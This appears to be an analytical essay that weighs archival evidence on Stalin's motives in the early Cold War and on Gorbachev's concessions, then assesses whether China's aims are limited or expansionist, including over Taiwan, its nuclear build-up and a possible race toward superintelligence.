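British and Soviet troops occupied Iran in 1941 and promised to leave within six months of the war's end. Documents from Baku, which the Cold War International History Project published in *New Evidence on the Iran Crisis 1945-46*, show Moscow's plans for the Soviet-held north. On June 21, 1945, Stalin's State Defence Committee ordered oil prospecting there. The drillers were attached to the army's staff as a "hydrogeological detachment", a name that suggests a search for water. Fifteen days later the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, told its officials to organise a separatist movement in Iranian Azerbaijan and several neighbouring provinces. It set aside a million foreign-currency rubles and called for combat groups with foreign-made weapons, which would have been harder to trace.

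Outsiders had guessed most of this. *Russia bullies a neighbour* (Philps, 2015) reprints a British magazine's comment from December 1945 that the Russians were using "a disaffected minority for political ends".

Soviet troops stayed in Iran past the withdrawal deadline of March 2, 1946, but had left by May. Stalin (1946), in *Joseph V. Stalin to Ja'far Pishevari*, explained the withdrawal to the separatist leader, who felt betrayed. He wrote that if Soviet troops stayed in Iran, the British could justify keeping theirs in Egypt and Greece, and the Americans theirs in China. He argued that withdrawing would therefore help "the liberation movement in the colonies". He added that Iran had no revolutionary crisis of the kind Lenin had exploited in 1905 and 1917, and that Pishevari's movement had served to frighten Tehran into concessions.

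Stalin didn't mention oil, but in April Iran had agreed to a joint oil company. In October, Dekanozov reported telling the Soviet ambassador that the oil treaty was of "big political and economic importance" and needed parliament's approval (*Dekanozov telegram to Stalin*, 1946). Iran's army retook Azerbaijan that December. Iran's parliament rejected the treaty the following year, and Soviet troops did not return.

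Revisionists argue that American oil interests helped start the contest over Iran. *The Iranian Crisis of 1945–1946 and the Spiral Model of International Conflict* describes their view that American firms already controlled the oil of Saudi Arabia and Bahrain, that Iranian officials were courting those firms, and that the Truman administration manipulated the UN Security Council to force the Soviets out. The timing of the Soviet decision to withdraw counts somewhat against the claim about the Security Council. Gasanly, who used the Baku archives, finds that Stalin probably decided to leave soon after talks with Iran's prime minister failed in Moscow. On March 14, eleven days before the Security Council took up the crisis, the party chief in Baku warned Pishevari that the army might have to leave, though he attributed this to international developments.

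Orthodox historians see the decrees of 1945 as a plan of expansion that Stalin dropped when he met resistance. The American diplomat George Kennan had just predicted this behaviour in a telegram to Washington, writing that the Soviet Union "can easily withdraw -- and usually does -- when strong resistance is encountered", as quoted by the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. But a frightened state would also withdraw from a place that wasn't worth a war, so the retreat is better evidence of how much Stalin would risk than of why he went in.

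Soviet demands on Turkey raise the same question. In June 1945 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, demanded bases at the Straits, which connect the Black Sea with the Mediterranean, and the return of Kars and Ardahan, two eastern provinces that Russia had given up in 1921. When the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, asked about Turkey that December, Stalin named the Straits as one of two issues, according to the Soviet *Stalin Bevin meeting minutes* (1945). According to a U.S. State Department telegram of February 1946, an American diplomat suggested that only the Straits really mattered to Moscow, but the Soviet ambassador disagreed and said Kars and Ardahan were very important too.

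A foreign fleet that sailed through the Straits could attack the Soviet coast, so a security seeker would want to close them. The CIA's *The Soviet Union and the Problem of the Turkish Straits* grants this, but points out that closing them might turn the Black Sea into a Soviet lake and leave Turkey under Soviet domination. The demand for Kars and Ardahan is harder to explain by fear, since Turkey was in no position to attack anybody from there. Whatever Stalin's reason, the demands made him less safe. In Pomar, Stoner and colleagues' *Book Review Roundtable* on Radchenko's book, Onur İşçi agrees with Radchenko that they were a great blunder because they frightened Turkey into joining NATO.

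### The Marshall Plan, 1947

In June 1947 the American secretary of state, George Marshall, offered to help pay for Europe's recovery. Molotov went to Paris to discuss the offer and walked out within a week. When Czechoslovakia's government accepted an invitation to the next conference, Stalin summoned its leaders to Moscow, and they withdrew their acceptance. By September Moscow had set up the Cominform, an organisation to keep Europe's communist parties in line.

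Cox and Kennedy-Pipe argue that the Soviet Union had not yet chosen a Cold War when the United States offered Marshall Plan aid. In their view, Washington designed the offer so that Moscow would have to refuse, and tried to draw Eastern Europe away from Moscow. Bischof (2005), in *The Advent of Neo-Revisionism?*, quotes their central claim that the Soviet turn "followed rather than preceded the breakdown of negotiations" and is sceptical of it.

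The argument that the Marshall Plan led Stalin to consolidate his control of Eastern Europe has some merit for Czechoslovakia, where a coalition government lasted until a communist coup in February 1948. It is much weaker for Poland, where Stalin's allies had already rigged an election in January 1947, and for Romania and Bulgaria, whose Soviet-controlled governments the United States had refused to recognise in 1945. The Marshall Plan may have sped up the consolidation, but Stalin had started it earlier.

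Moscow did have something to fear from the Marshall Plan. According to the editors' note in *A Soviet Criticism of the Truman Doctrine and Marshall Plan*, a 1947 speech by the Soviet diplomat Vyshinsky, the plan threatened Soviet control of the eastern bloc as much as it revived fears of a strong Germany. A security seeker would fear a strong Germany, but so would almost anyone who had lived through the German invasion of 1941. Whether worrying about control of the bloc counts as fear or greed depends on why Stalin wanted the bloc, which historians disagree about.

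Gaddis (1998) says in *The New Cold War History* that Stalin believed until his death that capitalist states would never join together to contain him, because Lenin had taught that they were too greedy to cooperate. If so, he may have treated his neighbours roughly without expecting them to unite against him. His behaviour would then be slightly weaker evidence of how much he was willing to risk for expansion, since he would have thought the risk was low.

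### The Berlin blockade, 1948–49

The Allies had divided Germany and Berlin into occupation zones, and Berlin lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. In the spring of 1948 the Western powers decided to form a West German state, and in June they introduced a new currency in their zones. Soviet forces then cut the roads, railways and canals to West Berlin. American and British aircraft supplied the city for almost eleven months, until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

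The documents include evidence of both fear and ambition. In March 1948, before the blockade, the East German communist Wilhelm Pieck told Stalin he would be glad to see the Western powers leave Berlin. According to Pieck's notes, Stalin suggested that together they might manage to drive the Western powers out. In August Stalin told the Western ambassadors that he didn't want to force them out, but wanted them to withdraw the new currency from Berlin and postpone the West German state.

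Orthodox historians can argue that Stalin told Pieck what he really wanted and that his remark to the ambassadors was diplomacy. Leffler's side can reply that a Soviet leader seeking security had most reason to fear a West German state with the Ruhr's industry and American backing, and that Berlin was the best place to apply pressure. Stalin could have had both aims, and would have been content with either result. Soviet fighters harassed the airlift's planes but never tried to shoot them down, although that would have been the quickest way to take the city.

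Radchenko has a different explanation for Stalin's stubbornness in such quarrels. Stalin wouldn't compromise from what looked like a weaker position, and American officials, who thought he understood only force, kept putting him in one. At a conference in London in 1945, the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, told Molotov that a dispute over some Greek islands would leave the Soviet Union alone against four other powers. Radchenko thinks this remark was one of the main reasons Stalin had Molotov block the whole conference.

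### Approving the Korean War, 1950

The documents on the Korean War changed more minds than any others. Some revisionists had argued that Kim Il Sung attacked South Korea on June 25, 1950, on his own initiative, or that the South had provoked him. Soviet telegrams, some of which Russia handed to South Korea in 1994, show that Kim repeatedly asked Stalin for permission. Stalin refused in 1949, told him in January 1950 that he was ready to help, and approved the invasion in the spring, on condition that Mao agreed. Soviet officers then helped write the plan of attack.

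The initiative did come from Kim, and Stalin was careful enough to refuse to send Soviet ground troops. But he explained his change of mind by pointing to a changed international situation: the communists had won in China, the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, and the United States seemed unlikely to intervene. This is how a greedy state behaves once it thinks a defender lacks the will to fight, and it is the best evidence for ambition in the four episodes.

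Some historians still see fear in Stalin's decision to help North Korea conquer the South. Soviet diplomats had warned during 1949 that South Korea might invade the North after American troops left. Stalin's February 1950 treaty with Mao obliged him to give back a naval base and a railway in Manchuria, which may have made Korea's ports more attractive. He also worried that the United States would rearm Japan. These concerns were real, but they better explain why he would defend North Korea than why he would help it conquer the South. Even so, a ruler who expects a war with Japan in ten years might decide to take the whole peninsula first.

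### Was American mistrust reasonable?

Andrew Kydd, whose trust models appear earlier, covers these years in "The Origins of Mistrust", a chapter of his 2005 book on trust between states. He concludes that the traditional account was fundamentally right. In his view, the United States wanted security and began with some trust in the Soviet Union, its ally. He argues that the Soviet Union was suspicious and may have been expansionist, and that American officials drew reasonable conclusions from its behavior.

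Suppose an American official in 1945 thought there was a 20% chance that the Soviet Union was greedy. If each of the four episodes was twice as likely with a greedy Soviet Union as with a frightened one, the official should have put the chance at 80% by the end of 1950. A revisionist might answer that a frightened Soviet Union would have done nearly the same things, so each episode was only 1.2 times as likely with a greedy one. The chance then rises to 34%. Much of the historians' dispute is about which of these two ratios is closer to the truth, and historians have to estimate the ratio because no archive records it.

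Even with the revisionist's multiplier, the official would have been only 66% confident of facing a security seeker, just below the 67% threshold in the earlier trade example. Exaggerated estimates of Soviet strength would have raised that threshold by making misplaced trust look more dangerous. So American mistrust could be reasonable even if Stalin was mostly afraid. But the calculation looks stronger than it is because it treats the episodes as independent, when Moscow was partly responding to what Washington did in between.

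A historian who knows only that two states fell into a long conflict can infer that at least one of them was probably greedy, but not which one. In the earlier example of random pairs, with 70% security seekers, at least one rival is greedy in about 91% of conflicts. But the chance that the Soviet Union in particular is greedy is only 54%, the same as for the United States.

Kydd needs the historical record to judge whether Soviet expansion came from fear or ambition, and here the case against Moscow is fairly strong. Western European governments asked American troops to stay, while Soviet troops had to put down an uprising in Hungary in 1956. But in Kydd's models a stronger state is more likely to be expansionist, and in 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs and had by far the largest economy. Soviet leaders evidently didn't believe that it wanted only security. Stalin's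 treatment of Poland is also uncertain evidence of his plans for America, since a state can bully its neighbours and leave distant powers alone. Kydd doesn't present the history as a test of his models, because they allow so many patterns of behaviour that almost any sequence of events would fit one of them.

### Gorbachev's concessions

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985, and within six years most Western governments had stopped fearing an attack. Kydd attributes this to a series of acts, many of them unilateral, that an expansionist leader would not have chosen. The table lists the three most important acts and the main reason to doubt each.

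| Concession | What a greedy state would lose | Why a greedy but poor state might agree |
|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty with the United States (December 1987), which abolished both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | 1,846 missiles, against 846 American ones | It keeps thousands of long-range warheads that can hit the same targets |
| Unilateral cut of 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks (announced December 1988) | Much of its ability to invade Western Europe by surprise | It saves on pay and equipment |
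| Release of Eastern Europe (1989) | Territory and influence, the things it is greedy for | It saves subsidies and the cost of holding down angry populations |

The troop cuts were more convincing than their size suggests, because Gorbachev promised to withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with units trained to force river crossings. These forces would matter most in an attack, like the landing ships in the earlier example of a costly signal. Even so, George H. W. Bush paused talks with Moscow for a review when he took office in January 1989, and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said publicly that the Cold War wasn't over. Few officials could hold that view after Gorbachev let communist governments fall across Eastern Europe that autumn without sending in the army.

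Another explanation for the concessions is that the Soviet Union had run out of money. Kathryn Stoner, another reviewer, says that American technology and the failures of Soviet planning were already changing policy under Leonid Brezhnev, who led the country until 1982. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, and so did the income that had paid for Soviet imports. If poverty would have forced a greedy leader to make the same concessions, they were not evidence of Soviet motives, and the West should have expected trouble again once the economy recovered.

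The political scientist Archie Brown disagrees. In Rorotoko's *The Cold War* (2026), he calls it a consequential misunderstanding to think that Soviet leaders had no option by the mid-1980s but to end the conflict. Gaddis, who was on the other side of the old debate, gives Brown some support by noting that the Soviet Union collapsed with its military strength unimpaired. Lebow reports another view, that the underlying cause of the conflict's end was learning by Soviet leaders, who gave up their ideology and adopted their adversaries' values.

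Radchenko accepts that the economy mattered, but in his reply to the reviewers he argues that Gorbachev still wanted Soviet greatness, as his predecessors had, and hoped to win it as a moral leader by disarming and leaving Afghanistan. Gorbachev told the Politburo with satisfaction that world opinion of the Soviet Union was changing. If Radchenko is right, Western observers correctly saw that Gorbachev was harmless but wrongly thought he had stopped wanting prestige, when he was seeking it in a way that made his neighbours safer.

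Economic decline gave any Soviet leader a reason to change course, but it didn't determine the new course. In August 1991 senior officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, tried to overthrow Gorbachev. They faced the same shortage of money but wanted to hold the union together by force. So the concessions did reveal something about motives, but only those of Gorbachev and his allies. An observer in 1990 who concluded that Russia had permanently become a security seeker would have had to reconsider when Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

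### What the open files leave undecided

Thirty-five years after the Soviet collapse, historians know far more about who ordered what. Few now doubt that Moscow organised the Iranian separatists or approved Kim's attack. They agree less about motives. Fawcett (2014) wrote in *Revisiting the Iranian Crisis of 1946* that the main actors' motives still needed exploring, even though the secret decrees were in print.

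Stalin's motives are hard to establish partly because he seldom had to explain himself, and when he did, he adapted the explanation to his listener. He talked to Bevin about the Straits, and to Pishevari, a revolutionary, about Lenin and the liberation of the colonies. He gave Pieck and the Western ambassadors opposite accounts of Berlin. The documents are authentic, but any of them may record what Stalin said to persuade his listener rather than what he believed.

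Radchenko says that scholars who ask whether security or ideology drove Stalin are separating things "that in reality cannot be disentangled", though he grants that the categories help in framing questions. Stalin might have sought security for the sake of ideology, wanting a buffer of client states to protect a Marxist regime. Or he might have used ideology for the sake of security, spreading Marxism to the buffer states in order to control them. His orders to officials would read the same either way.

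That goes a little too far, because the question is meaningful even if nobody can answer it. Stalin would either have stopped expanding once he was sure he was safe, or continued. He was never sure, so the archives can't show which he would have done. The closest thing to a test is the six months after Yalta, when the Allies had accepted much of his sphere of influence and Germany, his most dangerous enemy, was collapsing. He stayed out of Greece and made a treaty with Chiang Kai-shek, as a satisfied ruler might, but he also demanded Kars and Ardahan from Turkey, asked for Libya and ordered the creation of a separatist movement in Iran.

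The documents show how much Stalin would risk much more clearly than they show his motives. He withdrew from Iran, let the Berlin airlift through and refused to back Kim Il Sung's invasion of South Korea until he thought the Americans would stay out. Knowing this could have been more useful to an American president than knowing Stalin's motives, because it meant that a firm, limited response would probably stop him whether he was greedy or afraid. But the president still couldn't have known from it how far he could go beyond that, in building up arms or rebuilding Germany, before a frightened Stalin became more dangerous than a greedy one.

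## Is China a status quo power or a revisionist one?

Outsiders can't read most of Xi Jinping's orders, so they have to judge China by what it does and what its leaders say in public. The 2017 US National Security Strategy called China a "revisionist" power that was challenging the American-led order (Termine and Natalizia, *China may be challenging the US-led international order*). Many American officials in both parties now agree. Some scholars think China is mostly a status quo power, content with the existing order apart from some territorial claims that are older than its Communist government.

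Even a security seeker might want to change an international order that lets a rival's warships patrol its coast, so classifying China as a status quo or revisionist power doesn't settle whether it is greedy.

### Johnston's five questions

In *Is China a Status Quo Power?*, Alastair Iain Johnston (2003) asks five questions to judge whether a state is status quo or revisionist. Does it join the institutions that regulate how states behave? Does it break their rules once inside? Does it try to rewrite the rules so that they no longer serve their original purpose? Does it clearly want a radical redistribution of power? Is it working towards one, with military force as a critical tool?

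Johnston concluded that in some areas China behaved more like a status quo power. It had joined many international organisations that it had stayed out of under Mao, and it entered the World Trade Organization in 2001. But its economy was then only about a seventh the size of America's. A country that weak was unlikely to try to redistribute power by force, whatever it wanted, so the answers to his last two questions couldn't reveal much yet.

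Johnston later argued in *China in a World of Orders* (2019) that there is no single American-dominated order for China to accept or reject. Military affairs, human rights, trade, the environment and information each have their own order, and China supports some, resists others and partly supports the rest. For example, it defends the principle that governments shouldn't interfere inside each other's borders, and it rejects much foreign scrutiny of its human rights record. Termine and Natalizia similarly think China is an "incremental" revisionist that uses moderate methods.

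Assessing a state's support for each order separately is more accurate than giving it a single label, but it makes an overall score nearly useless. A state could support nine orders out of ten and still be willing to go to war to overturn the tenth. Its neighbours need to know which order it resists and how much it would risk to change that order.

### The case that China wants more

Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden administration, argues in *The Long Game* (2021) that China has been trying to displace the United States since the end of the Cold War. He compared many Party documents, including leaders' speeches and memoirs, with China's actions, and he divides the effort into three phases.

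After the Tiananmen protests, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse, China's leaders saw the United States as their main threat and quietly tried to blunt its power in Asia. After the 2008 financial crisis made the United States look weaker, they began to build a regional order of their own. From about 2016, when Britain voted to leave the European Union and Americans elected Trump, they extended the effort to the rest of the world. China's navy first concentrated on submarines, mines and missiles, which can keep an enemy's ships away, and after 2008 it turned to aircraft carriers, which can project power over a distance.

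Fear explains the first phase well, since a security seeker that had watched American aircraft destroy Iraq's army in 1991 would also have bought submarines. The later phases look more like ambition, because China did more as the danger seemed to shrink. But a frightened state might also wait until its rival was weak to build the defences it already wanted.

John Mearsheimer makes a similar forecast for any state as powerful as China, based on offensive realism rather than Party documents. In his theory, China could be revisionist without being greedy, because it would expand to be safe.

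Elizabeth Economy argues in *China's Alternative Order* that Xi's ambition to remake the world is undeniable. She says he wants to dissolve America's alliances, purge what he calls "Western" values from international bodies, and end the dollar's dominance and Washington's control over critical technology. Fear could explain much of this, since a country that worries about sanctions and embargoes has good reason to want alternatives to the dollar and its own technology. Fear of foreign attack doesn't explain the wish to change the values of international bodies, though the Party's fear of losing power might.

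### Twelve thousand articles

*What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025) is the best-known recent case that China's aims are limited. The paper draws on 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches from *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, and *Qiushi*, its policy magazine. It uses software to help analyse three phrases: "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States".

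"What Does China Want?" (Kang, Wong and Chan) concludes that China is a status quo power that worries more about stability at home than about expansion. It cares about its borders, its sovereignty and its foreign trade. Almost all of its major concerns date back at least to the Qing dynasty in the nineteenth century, and none of its core interests began with Xi. Kang, Wong and Chan find little talk of global leadership, and they say China doesn't offer "socialism with Chinese characteristics" as a model for others.

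Scholars usually expect a state's interests to grow with its power, but Kang and colleagues say that China's claims were either resolved or stayed the same as its economy grew from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023. If they are right, China didn't develop new territorial ambitions as its national income grew fourteenfold, but it also didn't give up its claim to Taiwan.

They see no evidence that China wants to conquer countries it doesn't already claim, and they think a hostile American military posture in the Pacific may create unnecessary tension. They are arguing against people such as Elbridge Colby, now a senior Pentagon official, who has written that if China subjugated Taiwan, the Philippines would be a natural next target and Vietnam might be another.

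### What China says it wants

*International Security*, which published the article, printed four critical letters and a reply in 2026. Jamie Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, welcomes the challenge to the consensus but objects that the data show only "what China says it wants". Kang and his co-authors had admitted that they couldn't know whether the stated goals were empty rhetoric. They answered that the statements at least show what China wants its own people to believe, but as Gruffydd-Jones points out, a government may not believe what it teaches.

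The number of articles doesn't help much with this problem. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that China seeks hegemony. Suppose also that China would publicly deny it 95% of the time if it didn't seek hegemony and 90% of the time if it did. One denial should lower the estimate from 30% to 29%. A hundred independent denials would lower it to 0.2%, but the hundred articles all follow one editorial line, so together they provide little more evidence than one.

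A commentary in Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a newsletter post about the article, offers another defence of this evidence. Beijing repeats its peaceful message in schools, on the evening news and in Party training, which makes it politically harder to contradict later. In the terms of Patell and Guest's signalling scheme, the message ties the government's hands. But this constraint is weak, because the Party controls the schools and the news and could change the message. Beijing also teaches its citizens that Taiwan is Chinese, so a war over Taiwan wouldn't contradict what they had learned, and the message would be a greater obstacle to invading the Philippines.

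Two other critics, Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall, object to counting words. According to a summary of Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026), in *Correspondence*, they argue that Beijing usually attacks the United States through euphemisms. For instance, a search for the country's name would miss the "outside forces" in Wei Fenghe's 2022 remarks on Taiwan.

The letters also include a criticism that would hold even if every Chinese statement were sincere. China's goals may not have changed, but it has stepped up its operations and taken more risks as its power has grown, as its clashes with neighbours show. Suppose an island is worth 100 units to a state, and a war for it would do the state 40 units of damage, win or lose. With a 10% chance of winning, attacking would lose the state 30 units on average, so it leaves the island alone. If its army improves enough to raise that chance to 50%,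 attacking would gain it 10 units on average. Its aims are the same, but it has moved from Schweller's status quo category to his revisionist one.

Minran Liu, a lecturer at the University of Queensland, thinks the sceptics should face the same test as Kang and his co-authors. In *We want to know what China wants*, published in Pearls and Irritations, Liu observes that people often answer a question about China's intentions with evidence about its power and political system. If they treat military expansion as a sign of ambition, and fear of containment as proof of ambitions worth containing, no Chinese behaviour could change their minds.

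### Taiwan: recovering territory or taking it?

Kang and his co-authors overstate the agreement over Taiwan when they list it with Hong Kong, Tibet and Xinjiang as places that the rest of the region has agreed are Chinese. The Qing dynasty ceded the island to Japan in 1895, Chiang Kai-shek's government took it over in 1945 and retreated there in 1949, and the People's Republic has never governed it. Many governments have no formal relations with Taiwan, but the United States, for example, only "acknowledges" Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China.

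China can be called a status quo power because its claim to Taiwan is old, and a revisionist one because acting on that claim would change who governs 23 million people. The historical claim doesn't determine whether China's aim is greedy either. On Glaser's definition, China is greedy over Taiwan if it would be just as safe without the island. It might be less safe, since a hostile force based there would be close to China's coast, and the Party may fear that losing Taiwan for good would bring down its government.

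Glaser argues that the security dilemma between the United States and China is mild across the Pacific but severe over Taiwan. Distance, water and nuclear weapons that can survive an attack make both homelands easy to defend. Over Taiwan, Chinese officials regard even the use of force as a matter of security, while the United States rejects force as a way to settle the dispute. Glaser therefore thinks that, strictly speaking, the two countries disagree about the political status quo, and that a security dilemma makes the disagreement worse.

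Even purely defensive weapons in Taiwan could frighten China. An anti-ship missile that couldn't reach any Chinese city would still make China less able to coerce or invade the island, and might make Taiwan more willing to declare independence. Glaser concludes that the United States has only bad options: strengthen Taiwan's defences and frighten China, or end its commitment to fight for Taiwan and perhaps invite an invasion.

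He says there is nothing in between, but other scholars have proposed combining defence with assurances. In early 2024 Bonnie Glaser, Jessica Chen Weiss and Thomas Christensen argued that Washington and Taipei weren't doing enough to assure Beijing of their intentions. Kuo, Hunzeker and Christopher (2024), in *Scared Strait*, agreed that deterrence needs assurances as well as threats, but denied that the three governments were in a security dilemma. The Asan Forum's *Deterrence, Assurance and China's Agency in its Taiwan Policy* suggests that perhaps no assurance would change Xi's determination to make Taiwan part of China.

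Assurances can help even if Xi's determination never changes. With the earlier numbers, if waiting carries a 50% chance that Taiwan will declare independence, a loss of 30 units for China, then waiting is worth −15 on average. China therefore attacks if its chance of winning is above 25%, for example at 30%.

Suppose new defences cut China's chance of winning to 20% but embolden Taiwan, so that the risk of a declaration rises to 80%. Waiting is then worth −24, the threshold for attacking falls to 16%, and China still attacks. If Washington and Taipei instead strengthen the defences and convince Beijing that the risk is still 50%, the threshold stays at 25% and China waits. China wants the island equally in all three cases. So combining defences with assurance can work against a state that is both greedy and insecure, provided that Beijing believes the assurance.

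According to Griffith University's *Half right, all wrong*, Beijing has long preferred "peaceful reunification" through economic incentives, political pressure and coercion short of war. On that reading, the build-up around Taiwan is a reaction to perceived threats, not the start of a planned expansion. This is plausible, but a government that hopes to gain Taiwan by pressure needs credible forces just as much as one that plans to invade.

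### Reefs, warheads and institutions

People who disagree about China's aims rarely disagree about the basic facts. The table shows how each side interprets three of them.

| What China has done | As evidence of limited aims | As evidence of wider ambition |
|---|---|---|
| Built artificial islands and bases in the South China Sea | It is defending an old claim, and its neighbours build on reefs too | It is imposing the claim on weaker states |
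| Enlarged its nuclear arsenal | It wants to be sure of surviving an American first strike | It wants to scare off American help for Taiwan |
| Founded new international institutions | It wants a say that matches its size | It wants institutions that it can control |

China's claim in the South China Sea follows a line that Chiang's government drew on a map in the 1940s. Kang and his co-authors point out that every country in the region is reclaiming land and militarising islets. But in 2016 an international tribunal found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights inside the line, and China rejected the ruling. Pekingnology suggests asking whether China's growing power has widened the set of issues over which it will use coercion, or only led it to enforce old claims harder. In the South China Sea, the second answer fits better. The difference matters to countries that China has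 no claim against, though perhaps not to a Filipino fisherman facing a Chinese coastguard ship.

The US Defense Department estimated that China had a little over 200 nuclear warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by mid-2024, and expected more than 1,000 by 2030. Safety could explain much of this growth. If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each warhead independently, as in the earlier example, its chance of destroying them all would be 13% with 200 warheads and 0.2% with 600. But the larger arsenal could also make an American president hesitate to defend Taiwan, even if China built it only to be safe.

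Military spending is just as ambiguous. China's announced defence budget for 2025 was just under $250 billion, while Kang and his co-authors put its annual spending at almost $300 billion, against $810 billion for the United States in 2023. Their figure is less than 2% of China's economy. Chinese officials can truthfully call this a modest share, but Japanese officials can reply, also truthfully, that even a constant share of an economy that has grown fourteenfold pays for an enormous build-up. China's navy has more than 370 ships and submarines by the Pentagon's count, more than any other navy.

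Scholars also debate whether China will reform the existing order from inside or build its own (Lim and Ikenberry, *China and the logic of illiberal hegemony*). China has done some of both. It founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016, and holds about 26% of the votes, enough to block major decisions, which need 75%. America has a similar position in the World Bank, where its roughly 16% of the votes can block changes to the charter, which need 85%. Founding such a bank is consistent with wanting influence, but copying the American model hardly suggests a wish to overthrow the system.

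China sometimes defends the status quo at the United Nations because it benefits from it. The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Report 2025* accuses China of promising to lead global governance reform while blocking serious reform of the Security Council, where it has a veto. NBR's *China's Middle-Power Practices with Great-Power Outcomes* reports that China pushes debates into the General Assembly, and suggests that it may be learning what works from experience rather than following a grand design. *China's ambitions are narrower than Washington thinks* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2026) adds that a country as large as China forces others to adjust even when it isn't trying to change the world order.

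### How Washington looks from Beijing

Chinese leaders have to guess American motives too. In March 2023 Xi said that Western countries led by the United States had pursued "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. Kang and his co-authors cite the Chinese scholar Jia Qingguo for the view that much of Washington's talk of a China threat comes from worry about the United States' own position. On Jia's account, the United States wants to keep its rank, which this report counts as a greedy motive unless American safety depends on being first.

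Glaser gives an example of how this suspicion can grow. Under President Obama, the United States responded to China's stronger conventional forces by moving more of its own forces to East Asia. China thought the American forces already there were more than enough for their stated purposes, so it saw the increase as a sign of hostility. Kydd's spiral model works the same way.

Chinese accounts of the international order also begin with a grievance. Carnegie Endowment research (2019) on how countries describe the order notes that, after the Chinese civil war, much of the world recognised the government in Taiwan as legitimate. The People's Republic didn't take China's seat at the United Nations until 1971. A government that joined the order after others had written most of the rules may think it fair to change some of them.

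The United States also does poorly on some of Johnston's questions. It invokes the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea against China but has never ratified it. It has blocked new judges for the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which has been unable to work since 2019 as a result. President Trump has declined to rule out using force to gain Greenland. An official in Beijing who applied the questions fairly could reasonably doubt that the United States is a status quo power, though these examples don't show that it is more dangerous than China.

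Scobell and He (2026) think major powers rarely see themselves as their rivals see them, and that China is somewhat worse at this than the United States. If so, Beijing may not realise how threatening its build-up looks and may mistake a frightened response for an aggressive one.

Some Chinese scholars deny that their country wants America's position. In *What Does China Want?*, a podcast interview with Kang and his co-authors, Kaiser Kuo (2025) quotes Da Wei of Tsinghua University, who thinks China has neither a strong appetite nor the capability to fill the gap left by the United States under Trump. The lack of appetite might last as China grew stronger, but the lack of capability would not.

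### Is China racing to superintelligence?

In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues concluded that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and they say China isn't obviously talking or acting, "at any rate in public", as if it wants to build superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who writes that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance through superintelligence comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors". Some of those actors are technology companies with an interest in the policies the story supports.

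The phrase "in public" matters because a government with a secret programme would also avoid talking about it. The absence of visible preparations is better evidence, since very large data centres are hard to hide. But American export controls limit China's access to advanced chips, which may partly explain its restraint.

Some evidence points the other way. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. The month before, Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, had described artificial superintelligence as the company's goal. The Chinese government's 2017 AI plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. A company's goal isn't necessarily its government's, and a country can try to lead in innovation without racing to dominate others, but an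 American official would be unwise to ignore Wu's statement or the plan.

Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race becomes widely accepted. They also note that the US has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, including by allowing conditional sales of Nvidia's H200 chips, and they take this as a sign that Washington wasn't consistently racing either. That evidence became weaker when the Commerce Department tightened its limits again in November.

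### Observations that would separate the two readings

The most direct test, implied by Colby's prediction, is whether China would threaten the Philippines or Vietnam after gaining Taiwan. Anyone who fears that it would will not want to find out by letting it gain Taiwan. Other evidence is available sooner, though each piece could mislead.

The first is a new territorial claim. In 2013 *People's Daily* printed an essay by two Chinese scholars who argued that the status of the Ryukyu Islands, which include Okinawa and belong to Japan, was unresolved. Beijing hasn't made this an official claim. If it did, and began to teach it in schools, the argument that China's aims are old and fixed would be much weaker. Kang and his co-authors' method can't show whether today's peaceful statements are sincere, but it would be well suited to detecting such a change, because a government that needs public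 support for a war would probably have to prepare its citizens for it.

How China settles disputes as it grows stronger would also be evidence of its aims. A state with limited aims might give up a disputed valley on the Indian border in exchange for a peaceful frontier, while one whose aims grow with its power would wait, expecting better terms later. China compromised over many of its land borders when it was weaker, so a compromise now would be stronger evidence that its aims are limited.

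The current size of China's nuclear arsenal matters less than the size at which China stops building. At 1,000 warheads, the chance of a perfect first strike in the earlier example is about 1 in 23,000, so the need to survive one gives China little reason to build thousands more. However, the United States is planning a large missile shield, which would give even a China motivated only by fear a reason to continue. An observer would therefore have to compare the growth of China's arsenal with the growth of the shield.

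Washington could also make a small concession, such as delaying one deployment that Beijing has complained about, and watch the response. Suppose a China with limited aims would respond with some restraint of its own 70% of the time, and an expansionist China 35% of the time. An observer who started out 50% confident that China's aims are limited would become 67% confident after seeing restraint and 32% confident after seeing none. The concession has to be one that the United States and its allies could accept even if China gave nothing in return.
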